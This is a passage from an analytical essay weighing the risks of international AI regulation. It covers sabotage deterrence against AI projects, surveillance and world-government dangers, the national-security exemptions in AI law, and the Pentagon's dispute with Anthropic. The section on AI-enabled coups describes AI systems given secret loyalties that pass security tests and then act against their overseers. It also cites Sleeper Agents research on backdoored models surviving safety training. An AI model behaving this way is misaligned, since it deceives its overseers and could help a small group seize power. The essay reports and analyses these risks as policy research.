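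MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that sabotage may only delay a project. If attackers corrupt a model during training, the developer can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If attackers destroyed the same share of the chips on the first day of a 100-day training run, the remaining chips would finish about 12 days late. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, does not oppose force on principle. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

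Deterrence is also difficult because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, a point Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and the project costs 10. Trying is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of success. If rivals also threatened a penalty of 40 for trying, such as attacks on other industries, that threshold would fall to 50%. But MIRI warns that threats of broader punishment carry a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

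Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, and its refusal to negotiate would show other states what it intended. This is a reasonable defence of making the threat, but they concede that the threat might not prevent the breach.

Governments would also have to know when to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an "intelligence recursion", in which many AIs carry out AI research entirely on their own. But AI may take over research gradually, leaving rivals with no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines don't have to be exact, since American threats over cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are vague and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is weak, because everyone would notice if the grid went down. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence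 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress towards superintelligence is harder than the proposal assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats to win access for inspectors, but MIRI points out that a state needs some of that access before it can make a believable threat.

An attack on an AI project could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. And if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Hendrycks and Khoja think critics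 blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, and that agreed steps of escalation are safer than improvised ones. They may be right, but agreed steps would not make sabotage more likely to work.

People in Washington have begun to discuss the military option openly. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, said American agencies should start assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including strikes on data centres. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) reported this under a headline saying that the United States should bomb the data centres, which overstates his call for preparation. Two weeks earlier, CNAS (2026) had argued that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power. Leaders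 who accepted this would have less reason to attack a rival's project or rush their own.

Researchers at RAND would build on that second effect. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become resilient enough to withstand a rival's AGI, so that neither side expects a decisive advantage from getting there first. In the invented example, if resilience cut the value of winning from 100 to 30, sabotage would need a 67% chance of success, instead of 90%, to make the project not worth trying, with no added punishment.

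## Dangers that regulation itself could create

A body that could inspect any data centre, cut off a country's supply of chips and call for action against an illegal project would have powers that no international organisation has today. Whoever controlled it could use those powers for other purposes. This is one form of the risk substitution that Thierer warns about. Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, concede that their treaty would give up useful AI, open some routes to authoritarian rule, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and cost companies and investors money. They would accept all this because they expect a race to superintelligence to be worse.

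### The case for a strong global body

The best-known argument for such a body is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million were willing to use it on a city, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and the threat of prison would not stop them. The police would have to catch them while they were still preparing.

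Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that humanity will never invent a technology that destroys civilization by default. If it does, states might need to watch their citizens closely enough to stop almost anyone from using it. Some states would refuse to do this, or would want to use the technology themselves, so the world might also need an institution that could compel them to comply. He lists AI among the technologies that could one day give an advantage to whichever state strikes first.

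Bostrom calls the extreme version a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output.

An AI treaty would need far less surveillance than Bostrom's wearable tags as long as dangerous training takes thousands of chips, because inspectors could monitor data centres without monitoring homes. If ordinary computers became powerful enough for such training, governments would have to choose between something like the tags and giving up the ban. The power a regulator needs, and so the harm it could do, therefore depends partly on how fast better algorithms reduce the number of chips required.

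Bostrom briefly lists the drawbacks. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government would be a single point of failure. If a bad enough ideology or interest group captured it, he writes, "it could be game over for political progress". He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. But it doesn't require that power to be legitimate, so a single dominant superpower would be enough.

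### A tyranny with nothing outside it

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the danger more closely in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, even while millions starved. Their systems softened under successors who were no longer willing to accept such suffering, mainly, Caplan thinks, because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime could shut out the world, as communist Albania did, but it would then stop learning from other countries and eventually fall dangerously far behind them.

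A world government would have no rival that could overtake it, and its officials would have no other government to compare it with. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by its policies could not leave. An essay published by AEI argues that a society which treats its citizens as threats can't compete with freer ones, but that is reassuring only while freer societies exist.

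Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease, and raised it to 25% if only one country is left. In a post on Econlib (2008), he wrote that anyone whom the chapter made afraid for their future was taking him too seriously. He also grants that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action, though he thinks people have usually overestimated such dangers.

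An AI regulator would be much weaker than a world government. But suppose creating the regulator raised the chance of a world government by five percentage points. On Caplan's figures, the chance of a lasting world tyranny would then rise by about 1.2 points. If that tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the regulator would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 1.2 points to be worth having. Someone who puts the danger from superintelligence at 10% could easily accept that, but if the danger is only 1%, even eliminating it would not be enough.

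Some theorists, however, expect world governance to make people safer. *The Time of Perils* (2025) uses international relations theory to argue that a world system of governance is likely to emerge and would significantly reduce the risk of extinction. No such system has existed, so neither side can cite a historical example.

There is better evidence for a milder kind of capture, in which a powerful member pushes an international body to serve its own policy. In 2002 the United States led a campaign that removed José Bustani, the first head of the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons. It accused him of mismanagement, but Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which could have complicated the case for war. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful, but only after the war had begun.

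The draft treaty would leave its own regulator open to similar pressure. The United States and China would appoint its head, could recall them, and would set and fund its budget. Countries outside the treaty could own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence only under supervision. Each of the two powers could block the other, but other countries would have little protection if both agreed to hold back a commercial competitor and called it a safety measure.

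### Rules that leave out armies and spies

States write the rules, and each must consent to any limit on itself. They also run the police who would enforce that limit, and they can cite secrecy to refuse outsiders access. This helps explain why laws on AI tend to be strictest for companies and weakest for governments.

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The EU amended this article in 2026 but kept the exclusion. The preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 24*, justifies the exclusion by citing the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and the role of international law in military matters. The Council of Europe's convention has a similar gap.

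The AI Act covers a police force that uses face recognition to find thieves. It doesn't apply to an intelligence service that uses the same software solely for national security, even if the developer built it for civilian customers. The two kinds of work overlap, since a police unit may be hunting both robbers and terrorists. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* explains that the line between them is hard to draw and that other EU law may narrow the exclusion. For example, the EU's court can still review a government's order that private companies take part in surveillance.

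The exclusion also refers only to AI systems, not to the general-purpose models inside them. A developer that sells a model to the public in Europe should therefore keep its duties for that model even if an army also uses it. A developer that builds a model only for an army would probably not have those duties.

Anthropic's agreement with the US Defense Department ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report*. The department insisted on "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On March 4, 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would stop it and its contractors from using the company's products in their operations.

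Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The judge found that the record pointed to retaliation for criticism and did not show that Anthropic could sabotage its model, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The judge wrote that national security was "not a blank check". A senior Pentagon official insisted after the ruling that the company was still designated (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). A second designation, under a different statute, was before another court.

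This is one judge's finding, and the government was expected to appeal, but it is evidence that officials may turn a security power against a company that tries to restrain them. Anthropic could at least go to a court independent of the Pentagon. The draft treaty's process for settling disputes between its members would be of little use to a company or researcher the regulator had treated unfairly.

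### AI-enabled coups

The exclusions matter most if the danger comes from inside a government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a tiny group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Until now a coup has needed many people's cooperation, and they can refuse. Hardliners failed to take over in Moscow in August 1991 partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this check:

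- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else.
- Someone who controls an AI project gives its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots pass their security tests, the army deploys them, and they then carry out the coup.
- A few insiders keep the most capable system to themselves and use its skill at cyberattacks, persuasion, planning and weapons design to gain power until they can take over.

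These scenarios are conjecture because nobody has attempted any of them. Secret loyalty has some experimental support. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to misbehave in response to a hidden signal, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that no totalitarian state has come close to lasting world dominance, but that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons could soon make it possible.

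A law like the AI Act would not stop a head of state from automating the army, because it exempts exclusively military systems. A ban on superintelligence would help more, since it would apply to governments and keep the most powerful tools out of everyone's hands. But it would leave existing models available to any government that wanted to use them against its own citizens.

The way a ban ended could also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the restrictions once there was a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The people running that project would have exclusive access to the best system in the world, which could let them stage a coup. To make a coup harder, Davidson and colleagues propose sharing powerful systems among several groups, auditing the systems for secret loyalties, and having governments buy from several independent suppliers.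 But sharing also gives more people a chance to misuse or steal a system, which raises the risk of terrorism.

### Lost benefits, sheltered firms and work that moves away

Today's models would stay available under the draft treaty, so it would mostly give up the benefits of AI that doesn't exist yet, which nobody can measure. If stronger AI would end malaria ten years sooner, a halt would lead to about six million more deaths, since malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. The halt would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. If the lost benefits were ten times as large, it would have to lower that chance by ten times as much, and a person who considers extinction from AI very unlikely could reasonably oppose it.

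Evidence from other technology rules shows that such losses can be substantial. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the EU's privacy law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store, and that half as many new apps appeared afterwards as before. Many of the lost apps may have been worthless, or intrusive in the way the law was meant to prevent.

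The same privacy law also helped large firms for a time. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites dropped some of their outside technology suppliers, and that smaller suppliers lost most. Concentration in that market rose by 17%, but the overall effect had faded by the end of 2018. The claim that regulation will protect the leading frontier AI companies is still mostly conjecture, and the revenue tests in the American laws reduce the danger. But under the global cap in the draft treaty, companies could go on selling models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, while nobody could train a new one of that size to compete with them.

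Regulation can push work to less careful places, as happened with self-driving cars. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had no permit for them. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018, one of its cars killed a pedestrian there, and federal investigators listed Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing causes. A single case can't show how often this happens. For AGI, Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

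Wider coverage reduces this last problem, because there are fewer places to move to. But it increases the danger that Caplan describes, because a regulator that reaches every country leaves people nowhere to escape its mistakes.

Inspections could also expose a developer's secrets to a rival, as has happened with weapons inspections. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that their spies had worked under cover on UN inspection teams in Iraq, and the inspectors never returned under the same mandate. A similar discovery could end a treaty between AI powers.

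### What each safeguard would prevent

Scher and colleagues respond to the charge of authoritarianism by proposing shared control, narrow authority and transparency. Shared control is the best protection against one country seizing the regulator. The draft treaty provides it by giving the United States and China vetoes, and it limits the regulator's head to two four-year terms. None of this prevents the two countries from abusing the regulator together. Adding council members with vetoes would help, but each new veto would make it harder to act against a real breach.

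A narrow mandate guards against a slow drift towards world government, because an agency that may only count chips would be a poor tool for controlling speech or elections. It also limits the loss of useful AI. The mandate is weakest as a safeguard in research, where the treaty would have officials decide which ideas are too dangerous to pursue and track the people able to pursue them.

Expiry dates keep emergency powers from outlasting the emergency, but only if the official who uses the powers can't renew them alone. An American president declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. Such emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents were still renewing this one in 2025. The draft treaty's 30-day limit on emergency changes is a better safeguard because no single official could extend the changes, though a necessary change could lapse too.

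Open procedures make bias easier to spot. If the regulator had to publish its rules, votes and reasons, a country that lost its chips could show that it had treated others more leniently. But publishing what inspectors see would make leaks worse. The regulator could publish how it decided while keeping code and the locations of chips secret, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator about some of the evidence.

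The right to withdraw weakens a ban, but it would also protect members if the regulator abused its power. Caplan considers an outside world essential, and the right to withdraw is the closest thing to one in a treaty.

The last reply is that doing without regulation also concentrates power. Scher and colleagues expect that a private company would probably build superintelligence first, perhaps with government help, and that between one and ten people might then control it. Caplan doubted in 2008 that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep its monopoly long enough to dominate the world. Leading developers are only a few months apart today, which supports his view, but a company whose AI could do its research might pull ahead much faster. A captured regulator would still be just as dangerous, but anyone who rejects a treaty for fear of tyranny needs another way to stop a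 few people from controlling superintelligence.
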